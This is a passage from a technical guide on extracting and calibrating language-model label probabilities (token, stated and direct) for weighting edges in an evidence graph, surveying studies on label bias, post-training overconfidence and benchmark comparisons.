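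An interface can also return placeholders instead of real log-probabilities. When Chen and colleagues tried DeepSeek V3, the official interface gave every candidate token a log-probability of −9999, and every label probability came out as 0 or 1. A program that doesn't check for placeholders will treat those 0s and 1s as complete certainty.

### A preference for one letter

Letters make convenient labels because each is a single token, but a model may give one letter more probability regardless of what it stands for. Plaud and colleagues measured this by swapping the options for the same statement, so that A meant "true" in one prompt and "false" in the other. The probability of the same answer moved by an average of 23.2 percentage points for Mistral 7B, 19.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, 5.6 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 4.0 for Gemma 2 9B. All four are small open models about two years old. If support and oppose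 were the only labels, a shift of 23.2 points would change the signed weight by 0.46, which is nearly the whole weight of the long-running study in the coffee example.

A modest letter preference can cause a shift this large. Suppose a passage is evenly balanced, and the letter A adds 0.47 to the log-odds of whichever answer it stands for, while B adds nothing. The probability of support is then 0.615 when support is labelled A (log-odds of 0.47) and 0.385 when it is labelled B (log-odds of −0.47). The same preference has much less effect on probabilities near 0 or 1. At log-odds of 5, it moves the probability only between 0.989 and 0.996. Qwen's probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, so its small average shift does not prove that its letter preference is weak.

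Plaud and colleagues assign the letters at random for each question, which lets a constant preference average out over thousands of questions but doesn't correct any single edge. It is more reliable to ask about each passage three times, rotating the labels so that each one has each letter once, and to average the log-probabilities before renormalising. If the preference is a constant added to each letter's logit, this removes it exactly. It also corrects for any preference for the option listed first, which the swap test cannot separate from a preference for the letter.

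Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Mapping from Meaning* that rewording a question without changing its meaning can also produce a very different distribution of answers. When they spread a fixed number of samples over several paraphrases instead of repeating one wording, the resulting uncertainty scores were better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Where label bias comes from

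Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave an early account of these biases in GPT-3, which people then instructed by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. The model favoured labels that were frequent among the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and labels whose names are common words. Reordering four examples changed the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 on film reviews from 54% to 93%. In a task with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

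To measure the bias, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with "N/A". The model gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%, and since "N/A" contains no opinion, they attributed the excess over 50% to the prompt and the model. They then divided each label's probability by the probability the model gave that label on such empty inputs, which raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. They call this calibration, as in zeroing a scale, and note that it differs from matching confidence to accuracy.

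The correction does not carry over directly to an evidence graph, because an empty passage is neutral towards a claim and making its three probabilities equal would introduce an error. A better check is whether the passage's signed weight is close to 0.

Later models still differ widely in their default label. De Lima and colleagues asked six post-trained models to judge the same 999 claims without an evidence passage. Qwen2.5-14B answered SUPPORTS for 25% of them and Mistral 7B for 88%, although both were only slightly more accurate than chance. The same default may determine a model's label for passages it finds hard to judge.

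### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Even if label probabilities are extracted perfectly, their calibration depends largely on how the model was trained. A base model is trained to reduce its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. It can lower this loss by correcting miscalibrated probabilities. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives 0.7 to answers that are right 60% of the time. Its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696. If it gave them 0.6 instead, the loss would fall to 0.673.

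In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) turn this observation into a theory. They prove that a model has perfect confidence calibration exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence alone would lower its loss. They then assume that training has already found every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. For a long answer, the adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how its answers will be distributed. A one-token label meets this condition automatically, since the distribution over the next token is that prediction.

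More than 650 experiments tested the theory, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and questions about mathematics and general knowledge. Each experiment sampled 50 answers per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and compared the largest group's share with how often that group's answer was right. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, and small ones were about as well calibrated as large ones. With one-token labels, each label's share of repeated samples approaches its token probability, so the finding is also relevant to token probabilities.

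These results don't establish that edge weights are calibrated, for two reasons. The theory covers questions that resemble the training data, and a prompt about how a passage bears on a claim may not resemble that data. The experiments measured confidence calibration, and a model can be well calibrated in that sense while overstating support and understating opposition.

### What post-training changes

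Training for reward instead favours always giving the answer most likely to be right. Suppose again that there are two possible answers, one of them right 70% of the time, and that a right answer gets a reward of 1. If a model gives this answer with probability p, its average reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1, whereas log loss is lowest at p = 0.7. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, which limits the effect but doesn't remove it.

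The experiments fit this account. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many post-trained models were miscalibrated, typically overconfident. They also compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one trained further on example answers, and one then also trained to favour the better of two answers. The model stayed fairly well calibrated after training on examples, which uses log loss, but its calibration was significantly worse after training on preferences.

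Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effects of post-training and the chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. For six pairs of base and post-trained models, they read the token probabilities of the letters A to D on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test covering 57 subjects. The table gives the ECE for each.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
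|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Mean | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

The paper reports that post-training increases ECE by 13.1% and that the chat format brings the total increase to 15.8%. The means show that these are percentage points, and in relative terms ECE more than triples. Most of the increase comes from post-training itself, so removing the chat format lowers ECE by only 2.7 points. In all three families, the larger model has the lower ECE after post-training, but even the best of them, Llama 3.1 70B, has a higher ECE than its base version.

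The paper describes an ECE that covers all four options, but its figures better fit an ECE computed only on the chosen answer. In the chat format, Gemma 3 4B was wrong 41.9% of the time and had an ECE of 0.421. An ECE computed on chosen answers is this close to the error rate when the model gives nearly all of them a probability close to 1. Over all four options, the same behaviour would produce an ECE of only about 0.21.

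De Lima and colleagues found the same pattern when their six models judged claims from memory. Average confidence was between 0.83 and 0.96 on wrong answers, and at most 0.04 higher on right ones. Having a passage to read should make the task easier, but confidence can't serve as a useful edge weight if it is almost the same for right and wrong labels.

With an open model, a builder could use the base version for scoring. This would lower accuracy on MMLU by about five points, since the base models averaged 68% and the post-trained ones 73% in the chat format. If the base model needs solved examples to do the task, the biases that Zhao and colleagues described return, so the builder should balance the examples across labels and vary their order.

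### Labels read after written reasoning

Many systems ask the model to reason in writing before it gives a label. The label's token probability then tends towards 0 or 1, because the model computes it from everything written so far. Once the model has written "so the passage supports the claim", almost any other label would contradict it. The probability measures how well the label fits the reasoning, and most of the uncertainty is in which reasoning the model happened to write.

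In symbols, if r stands for a piece of reasoning, then

p(label | passage) = Σ p(r | passage) × p(label | passage, r)

Suppose that a model reasons about a passage before labeling it, and concludes in 70% of runs that the passage supports the claim. The token "Support" gets a probability of 0.99 in those runs and 0.01 in the others. Its average probability over all runs is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. A system that uses a single run records either 0.99 or 0.01, and may record the other value the next time.

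Averaging over independent runs recovers the 0.70, but slowly. The standard error is about 0.14 after ten runs and about 0.05 after 100. Even the exact average might not be calibrated. When Nakkiran and colleagues let base models reason through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples, so the models were underconfident. The theory allows for this because a model that needs to work through a problem cannot predict its own answer before it starts. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on harder ones, so no single correction would work for both.

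Saturation also makes labels impossible to rank against each other when they all score 1.0. Chen and colleagues found that asking for reasons before each label gave significantly lower AUROC than any of their other prompts. They suggest this is because recognising moral values doesn't call for analysis, but ties from saturation could also have contributed.

### Which models expose their probabilities

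Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read its logits. Access is less certain for commercial models. OpenAI's API reference, which uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its example request, warns that the available parameters vary by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, and refers readers to a separate guide for the exceptions. Posts on the company's developer forum indicate that support for log-probabilities has varied among earlier models. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirms that GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from 2025, accepts a request for the top 20 log-probabilities. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error to expect from the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

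A model may therefore reject a parameter even if it is listed, so a builder should send a test request to the exact version they plan to use. If token probabilities are unavailable, the builder can sample repeatedly, ask the model to state a probability, or use a service that returns option probabilities directly. For models that always reason first, losing the token probabilities matters less than it seems, because the final label's probabilities would mostly be close to 0 or 1.

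### Recovering a hidden probability from yes-or-no answers

Some interfaces hide the probabilities but let users set a logit bias, a constant that the system adds to a chosen token's logit before it picks the output. Plaud and colleagues use this to test whether a hidden probability exceeds any chosen threshold t. With two labels and an interface that always outputs the more probable one, they add

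bias = −ln(t / (1 − t))

to the logit of "support". Since the log-odds of support are the difference between the two logits, the model now outputs "support" exactly when its original probability was at least t.

Suppose the hidden probability is 0.72, which is log-odds of 0.94. To test a threshold of 0.8, the user adds a bias of −1.39. The log-odds fall to −0.44 and the model outputs "oppose", so the probability is below 0.8. For a threshold of 0.6, the bias is −0.41. The log-odds stay positive at 0.54 and the model outputs "support", so the probability is above 0.6. This places it between 0.6 and 0.8, and each further query can halve the range.

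Plaud and colleagues also add 50 to the logits of both labels, which keeps the model from outputting other tokens and leaves the difference between the labels unchanged. They checked the method on 4,000 queries to four open models whose true logits they could read, and every output was a label on the correct side of the threshold. The method covers only two labels, but a builder could extend it to three by comparing support with oppose and then support with neutral, since those two log-odds determine all three probabilities.

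Measuring a model's overall quality takes only one query per passage. For each labelled passage, the tester draws a threshold t at random between 0 and 1. If the passage supports the claim but the output is "oppose", the tester records 2(1 − t). If the passage opposes the claim but the output is "support", the tester records 2t. Otherwise the tester records 0. The average of the recorded values is an unbiased estimate of the Brier score. For example, if a supporting passage has a hidden probability of 0.7, the threshold exceeds it 30% of the time, and the output is then "oppose". The average value recorded in those cases is 0.30, so the average over all thresholds is 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09, which equals (1 − 0.7)². With 1,000 passages, the noise from the random thresholds adds at most 0.018 to the standard error.

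Calibration error is harder to estimate this way. The best number of bins grows as the fifth root of the number of passages rather than the cube root, so 1,000 passages allow about four bins instead of ten. Even so, with one query per question, the threshold method estimated ECE more accurately than stated probabilities or a single sampled answer in six of eight comparisons. Reconstructing each probability by repeated halving took four or five queries per question to match that accuracy.

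The method needs an interface that accepts a logit bias, and the model's first token has to be the label. If the bias of 50 also applied while a model was writing its reasoning, the model would output a label instead of the first word of that reasoning.

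## Probabilities the model states, compared with token probabilities

A builder who cannot read token probabilities, or who finds that they are almost always near 0 or 1 after written reasoning, can instead ask any model that produces text to write a probability. But the model generates the digits of "0.85" like any other text, so the stated probability can differ widely from the one it assigns to the label's tokens for the same passage. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about which is better.

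### Four ways to ask

The simplest method is to ask the model for one answer and its confidence in that answer. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked for the model's best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. Later studies have copied their prompt. For the long-running study in the coffee example, the model might reply "support" and 0.6, which doesn't show how the other 0.4 divides between neutral and oppose.

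Asking for the full distribution removes that ambiguity. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) told models to give a probability for every option, counted any omitted option as 0, and divided each number by the total so that they summed to 1. If a model writes 0.6 for support, 0.3 for neutral and 0.2 for oppose, dividing by the total of 1.1 changes the signed weight from 0.40 to 0.36.

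The model can also rate an answer it is given. A builder could put the label "support" in the prompt, ask only how likely it is to be right, and then do the same for the other two labels. The three ratings need not sum to 1. If they are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, they sum to 1.9, and rescaling turns the 0.9 for support into 0.47. Ratings are a more natural fit for checking a label the system already has, perhaps from another model.

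Any of these requests can be repeated and the results averaged, but averaging whole distributions preserves more information than averaging confidences. Suppose a model answers "support" in seven of ten runs and "neutral" in the other three, each time with a confidence of 0.95. The mean confidence is 0.95, which hides the disagreement between runs. The share of runs that chose "support" is 0.70. If the model had stated a probability for each label, with support first and neutral second, and gave (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) in the seven runs and (0.04, 0.95, 0.01) in the three, the mean probability of support would be 0.68. That mean reflects both the uncertainty within each run and the disagreement between runs, whereas the mean confidence reflects only the uncertainty within each run.

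Some published figures for repeated sampling look better than any working system could achieve. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples per question from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. The score appears to be the number of correct answers among the ten, which requires the answer key. A system that labels new passages has no answer key. It can count how often the samples agree, but they can agree on a wrong answer.

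### High numbers, and few of them

Stated confidences tend to be high whether or not the answer is right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, sampling ten responses to each mathematics problem. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as right ones.

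Cacioli's model was more extreme, with 97.7% of its stated confidences at the top of the scale, although it got only 57.2% of 1,000 trivia questions right. The stated confidences had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance. The entropy of the first token's distribution, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, had an AUROC of 0.701 on the same questions.

If a model states a probability of 0.95 for whichever label it picks, an edge weight built from that probability adds almost nothing to the hard label. A clear passage and an ambiguous one get almost the same weight. Overconfidence also worsens the Brier score. If the labels are right 60% of the time, stating 0.9 for all of them instead of 0.6 raises the score from 0.24 to 0.33.

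Models also use few distinct values, often round ones such as 0.9 and 0.95, so many passages end up tied. Offering a finer scale doesn't ensure that the model will use the extra values. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one plausible but wrong. The models gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of pairs.

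The fault is hard to train away. Wang and colleagues studied reinforcement learning that rewards a model for stating confidences with a low Brier score. They prove that the push towards or away from any value is proportional to how often the model states it, so a model that states 0.3 once in a thousand responses gets almost no signal that 0.3 would have been a better choice. In their experiment with Qwen3-8B, this training lowered ECE but did not raise AUROC, and the trained model had mostly moved its answers among the same few values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, while its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

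Part of the problem is the model's starting point, since further training on examples that include low confidences helps. When Cacioli fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on confidences derived from ten of its own samples, the AUROC of its stated numbers rose from 0.554 to 0.774. The fine-tuned model almost always stated either 5% or 95%, and those answers were right 22.3% and 77.1% of the time, respectively. Its confidences ranked answers much better but were still far from calibrated, and its accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Cacioli tried this version after a planned one failed, so the result should be replicated.

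### Wording against correctness

A stated probability should depend on whether the answer is correct, not on how it is worded. Kim and Kang found nearly the opposite. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, lists several acceptable forms of each answer. When Kim and Kang supplied the standard form instead of the first alternative on the list, stated confidence rose by an average of 0.114, although both were correct. Where the two forms actually differed, the rise was 0.152. The effect ranged from 0.030 for Llama 3 8B to 0.225 for Qwen3.5-9B.

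Correctness had a smaller effect. Across all four datasets, a right answer in its standard form got 0.056 more confidence than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question, and in 22% of pairs it got less. On TriviaQA, the standard form of the right answer got 0.074 more confidence than the wrong answer, but the alternative form got 0.019 less.

On questions a model had got wrong, it was also 0.044 more confident in its own wrong answer than in another model's, and about as confident in it as in the right answer. The prompt did not say who had written the answer, so the difference may simply reflect the model's existing beliefs about the question. Attribution can also affect confidence. Kim and Kang cite a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that chat models become less confident in their own answer when the prompt presents it as the user's.

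For an evidence graph, the danger depends on whether the model rates labels or claims. The labels "support", "neutral" and "oppose" are the same for every passage, so a preference for one of those words works like the label bias of token probabilities, and a builder can check for it in the same way. Claims vary in wording, so asking "How likely is this claim to be true, given the passage?" can lead the model to give higher probabilities to claims in familiar phrasing. Two paraphrases of the coffee claim could then get different weights from the same study.

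### A separate internal signal of accuracy

A language model may have information about its own accuracy even when its stated confidence is unreliable. Researchers can look for this information in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute from the text. They use a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations fitted to predict some quantity. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted two kinds of probe to open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One used activations from a prompt that asked only for a solution, and predicted how often the model would solve the problem in 50 attempts. The other used activations from a prompt that asked only for a confidence, and predicted the number the model would state.

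The probes for accuracy and stated confidence both worked. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of right answers, even though it used activations from before the model had written anything. On held-out questions, the best probes explained 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% in stated confidence.

The two probes relied on different information. Miao and Ungar compared the probes' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer, about what chance would produce, since any two random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Comparing ten directions for each quantity instead of one gave the same result, with average angles between 76.0 and 79.6 degrees against 79.1 for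 random sets. This suggests that the model does not compute its stated number directly from the signal that best predicts its accuracy. Accuracy and stated confidence could still be correlated across questions, because activations along perpendicular directions can rise and fall together.

Miao and Ungar also found one direction in the model's activations for stated confidence and another for accuracy, each by subtracting the average activations of low cases from those of high cases. When the prompt asked only for a confidence, the cosine similarity of the two directions reached 0.26. When the prompt also asked the model to solve the mathematics problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning that the direction for higher stated confidence pointed partly towards lower accuracy. This is a reason to try asking for the probability in a separate call, although the experiment used small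 models, and judging a passage may interfere with self-assessment less than solving a mathematics problem does.

The confidence direction also had a causal effect. Adding it to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B raised the average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45.3% to 85.8%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18.2%. Miao and Ungar used this to make the model state the accuracy probe's estimate for each question. Across the three base models, the ECE of the stated confidence fell from 0.149–0.360 to 0.033–0.107, while the token probability of the final answer had an ECE of at least 0.684 in all three. The high ECE of the token probability is consistent with labels read after written reasoning, which get probabilities near 1 even when the reasoning is wrong. The method needs access to the activations, so it can't be used with commercial models that are only available through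 an interface.

### How the dispute began

Tian and colleagues concluded in 2023 that stated probabilities were better calibrated than the model's own conditional probabilities. A year later, Xiong, Hu and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that agreement among sampled answers was a better guide than stated confidence. Kim and Kang point out in their review of this literature that neither of these seemingly opposite results came from a comparison with token probabilities in the strict sense. Tian and colleagues could not read token probabilities from the commercial models they tested, so they estimated them from how often each answer came up in ten samples. Xiong, Hu and colleagues also counted samples.

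Stated confidence did poorly in a larger comparison soon afterwards. Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, tested 12 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, using four styles of prompt. Stated confidence had the best score least often, and small models trained to predict whether an answer is right had it most often. This count is a little unfair to stated confidence, since only one of the four prompt styles asked for it, but Xia and colleagues also report that it did worst at every level of accuracy. No method was best in every case, and the best method varied with the style of prompt.

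That last finding raises a doubt about all such comparisons, because a new prompt usually changes the model's answers as well as their probabilities. A difference in calibration could come from either change.

### The same answers in three contexts

Kim and Kang removed the doubt by holding the answers fixed. They used five open post-trained models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral 3 8B) and four datasets of questions with short answers (TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and part of MMLU). Each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset had 734 to 1,155 questions. Every model answered each question once, using the prompt of Tian and colleagues, and stated a probability in the same reply. Kim and Kang then measured the answer's token probability with different text in front of it, keeping the answer, the stated probability and the grade of right or wrong the same.

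They computed the token probability of a whole answer as the geometric mean of the probabilities of its tokens, which stops long answers from scoring low just because they are long. They read it in three contexts:

- The bare context contains only the question followed by "Answer:", and the model's reply starts with the answer itself.
- The second context moves "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply.
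- The original context repeats the prompt that produced the answer, including its request for a probability, and puts the answer after "Guess:".

| Signal for the same answers | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability, bare context | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability, "Answer:" moved | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token probability, original context | 0.308 | 0.757 |

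By AUROC, the stated probability ranks answers better than the token probability from the bare context but worse than the token probability from the original context. Token AUROC was higher in the original context than in the bare one in all 20 combinations. AUROC depends only on order, so the original context must have changed the ranking of the answers, and rescaling the bare-context probabilities could not have produced the same improvement.

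The average ECEs for token probabilities look identical because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. For each combination, Kim and Kang defined the gap as the ECE of the stated probability minus that of the token probability. The gap averaged 0.304 in the bare context, and moving to the original context changed it by an average of 0.287, both ignoring sign. The choice of context therefore mattered about as much as the choice between the two signals. The signal with the lower ECE changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, and the confidence intervals confirmed the reversal in all 8.

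Which context had the lower ECE depended on the model's accuracy. Token probabilities averaged 0.149 in the bare context and 0.732 in the original one. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the first average is 0.55 too low and the second only 0.03 too high. For a model that is right 30% of the time, the first is 0.15 too low and the second 0.43 too high. Accordingly, the original context had the lower ECE in 8 of 10 combinations when accuracy was above 50%, and in none when it was below 50%. A low ECE in such cases reflects the difficulty of the questions more than the quality of the signal.

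Kim and Kang then changed the prompt one piece at a time to find the cause. When every reply started with "Answer:", adding an instruction to give only a short guess raised the average AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. Asking for a probability had almost no effect on ranking. When the reply started with "Guess:", AUROC was 0.759 without that request and 0.757 with it. The short-answer instruction probably helps because a chat model given a bare question often starts with a full sentence, so the probability of a bare name or number depends on the model's style as well as its belief. The instruction would reduce the effect of style.

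The context also changed the ECE gap in larger models, by an average of 0.306 to 0.359 in Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters and in Ministral 3 14B. The change was about half as large in the base versions of the five original models, where AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations. However, the analysis excluded many of the base models' replies because they did not follow the format.

### Earlier comparisons and the premise of stable measurement

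Two studies of the same model can reach opposite conclusions, without either making a mistake, if they read token probabilities in different contexts. Kim and Kang reviewed 12 published comparisons that used 15 methods in total. Nine methods took the token probability from a prompt that didn't ask for a confidence, and six from a prompt that did. For four of the 15, Kim and Kang had to infer the context from the description. Prompts that don't ask for a confidence also differ from each other, and switching between a bare question and a short-answer instruction was enough to reverse the conclusion in several combinations. The older results are therefore hard to combine into a general answer in either direction.

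The choice of grading rule had a similar effect. When Kim and Kang accepted only answers that exactly matched a listed one, accuracy fell and the ECE gap changed by an average of 0.181 in the bare context. It changed by only 0.005 in the original context, because both signals were already too high and the drop in accuracy raised both ECEs equally. In an evidence graph, the guideline that separates weak support from neutral serves as the grading rule, so a stricter guideline could change which signal looks better calibrated.

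For free-text answers, this experiment contradicts stable measurement, the first premise behind adding edge weights. Evidence labels are a more favourable case, because the model chooses from a short list and the prompt normally tells it to write nothing else. Kim and Kang tested a similar setup by offering lettered options on two of the datasets. For four of the five models, changing the context in this setup moved the ECE gap by at most 0.057, and the signal with the better AUROC never changed.

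The fifth model, Qwen3.5-9B, was an exception. Its ECE changed by 0.148 between contexts on MMLU and by 0.343 on SciQ, where it got 96.4% of the answers right. A model that accurate cannot be overconfident by more than 0.036 on average, so the SciQ change means that its probabilities were about a third too low in one of the two contexts. A shift of that size in p(support) would change a signed weight by at least as much. Qwen3.5-9B was also one of the two newest models in the test, so builders can't assume that the problem is disappearing. They can detect it with little computation by labelling the same hundred passages under two or three reasonable prompts and comparing the weights.

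Holding the prompt constant makes the errors in the probabilities consistent enough to measure, though it does not remove them. When a correction fitted in one context was applied in the other, the Brier score was worse than with a correction fitted in the right context in all 20 combinations. The average difference was between 0.049 and 0.149, depending on the method and direction. The probability also has to be measured in the context that produced the answer. Under the original prompt, a model gave an average of 0.187 more probability to answers it had produced under that prompt than to answers it had produced under a different instruction. This difference will affect a system that takes its label from one prompt and the label's probability from another.

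### Services that return probabilities directly

In 2026 several companies released models that return probabilities without writing any text. The user sends the material to judge and one or more questions, each with a fixed set of answers such as support, neutral and oppose. In a single pass, the model returns a probability distribution over the answers to each question. Examples include Jev, from TypeSafe AI; OpenAI's Decisions API, which runs on the company's GPT-6 Luna model; and Microsoft-Decision-1, which Microsoft trained from the open model Qwen3.5-9B.

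System1-Arena compares these services with ordinary language models. It covers 30 models, 29 of which have results on its 78,362 non-agentic questions, which call for a judgment on a given input rather than a series of actions. They come from 87 tasks, including natural language inference, fact verification, forecasting and moderation. Chen and colleagues got probabilities in three ways. Seven closed models stated a full distribution. For 13 open models, they read the token probabilities of the option labels at the start of the answer. The rest returned probabilities directly. The table shows ten of the models.

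| Model | Source of probabilities | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Stated | 81.1% | 0.232 | 0.378 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Stated | 80.1% | 0.282 | 0.398 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Stated | 71.2% | 0.461 | 0.576 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Tokens | 73.9% | 0.474 | 0.522 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Tokens | 70.2% | 0.391 | 0.596 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Tokens | 64.8% | 0.640 | 0.704 |
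| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | Direct | 73.0% | 0.343 | 0.540 |
| Jev | Direct | 72.6% | 0.349 | 0.548 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Direct | 70.9% | 0.369 | 0.582 |
| OpenAI Decisions API | Direct | 68.6% | 0.424 | 0.628 |

These Brier scores run from 0 to 2. The last column is twice the model's error rate, which is roughly what the model would score if it always gave its chosen option a probability of 1. The match is approximate because some questions have a spread of human answers as their reference, and because the benchmark treats an unanswered question as an even distribution. The difference between this figure and the model's lower actual score is what it gains by expressing doubt. Gemma 4 31B gains very little because it gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999 on 87% of questions, but was right on only 73.9%.

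Neither method consistently gives better Brier scores. Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest Brier score with stated probabilities, but GPT-6 Luna, which also states its probabilities, has a worse score than Qwen3.8-27B with token probabilities, even though Luna is slightly more accurate. Among the models with token probabilities, Qwen3.8-27B is less accurate than Gemma but has a much better Brier score. Scores differ as much between models using the same method as they do between methods.

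The case for the direct services rests on comparing them with models of similar accuracy. Jev and GPT-6 Luna are within 1.4 points of each other in accuracy, but Jev's Brier score is lower by 0.112. The Brier score combines calibration with how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, so Jev could be better at either or both. The direct services are also fast and cheap. Jev took about a third of a second per request and cost $0.052 per 1,000 requests, against 2.3 seconds and $10.38 for Claude Opus 5.5.

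Chen and colleagues applied each of the three methods to different models, however, so the table can't show what would happen if a builder switched method and kept the model. They did not read token probabilities from the closed models or ask the open ones to state a distribution. The closest comparison to a controlled test is the Decisions API against GPT-6 Luna, since both use the same underlying model. The API was 2.6 points less accurate, but its Brier score was 0.037 lower. This favours direct probabilities over stated ones, though it is a single pair. Microsoft-Decision-1 and Decision-2.0-Vega-27B had better accuracy and better Brier scores than the open models they came from, but their developers had trained them further, so the gain was not due only to how the probabilities were read.

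Reasoning before the answer made the model more overconfident here too. When Qwen3.8-27B could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, its accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.6%, but its average confidence rose from 81.4% to 97.4%. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 11 to 22 percentage points, and the Brier score worsened from 0.391 to 0.430.

The benchmark reports only accuracy for two columns whose tasks are closer to those in an evidence graph. The text-classification column covers ten tasks, including natural language inference and stance detection. The subjective-judgment column covers moral verdicts, opinions, ratings by people of different backgrounds, and how persuasive arguments are.

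| Model | Text classification | Subjective judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.7% | 79.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 72.4% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.7% | 65.8% |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | 75.1% | 68.0% |
| Jev | 73.0% | 69.7% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 72.9% | 60.5% |
| OpenAI Decisions API | 69.8% | 38.3% |

On text classification, the direct services score close to the cheaper closed models and a few points below the best. The gaps are much larger on subjective judgment, where the Decisions API scores 30.7 points below GPT-6 Luna although they share a model. Refusals may explain part of the difference, because the API always refuses the same requests and gets no credit for them. A graph about a contested moral or political claim could lose edges this way, and the missing passages would not be a random sample.

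A good average score also reveals little about the direction of the errors. Jev scores well on this benchmark, but in the stance test by Li and colleagues, it swapped "for" and "against" in a third of its mistakes.

### Choosing between the signals

With an open model that labels passages without reasoning first, token probabilities are the sensible starting point. They cover all three labels, aren't limited to the few high round numbers that models tend to write, and rank answers better than stated probabilities when the builder reads them from the prompt that produces the label. The builder should check whether most of them are above 0.999, as they are with Gemma 4 31B. If so, they add little information to the hard label, and a different model or a stated distribution may work better.

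Once the model writes out its reasoning, a token probability from a single run is a poor choice, for the reasons given earlier. Averaging whole distributions over several runs keeps the disagreement between runs, but takes several times as much compute. With a strong closed model, a stated distribution over all three labels is usually the only signal available, and the results for Claude Opus 5.5 suggest it can be a good one. The evidence against stated probabilities comes mainly from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the problem may be smaller in much larger ones. With any model, a confidence in only one label is worth avoiding because it doesn't determine the signed weight.

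Direct services make most sense for graphs with many thousands of edges, where a reasoning model would cost about 200 times as much. Before relying on one, a builder should test it on labelled passages and count refusals and swaps between support and oppose separately. A stated rating is the weakest option for checking a label or an answer from elsewhere, because it changes little between right answers and plausible wrong ones.

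Mixing the two signals in one graph can give some passages too much weight. Suppose a system normally uses token probabilities but asks the model to state a probability whenever a call fails, and the stated probabilities run 0.2 higher for the same passages. Passages behind the failed calls, which may be the longest ones, then count for more than the rest. If the system has to use both signals, its builder needs labelled passages scored both ways to put them on the same scale.

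## Correcting the probabilities with labelled examples

A builder who has a few hundred edges labelled by careful readers can use them to correct the model's probabilities without changing the model. The builder fits a formula that brings the probabilities closer to the labels, then applies it to every other edge. Correcting overconfidence takes few labelled edges, though correcting a lean towards one label takes more. No formula can recover a distinction that the scores don't contain.

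### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, raises each label probability to the power 1/T and divides by the total:

corrected p(k) = p(k)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T), summed over all labels j

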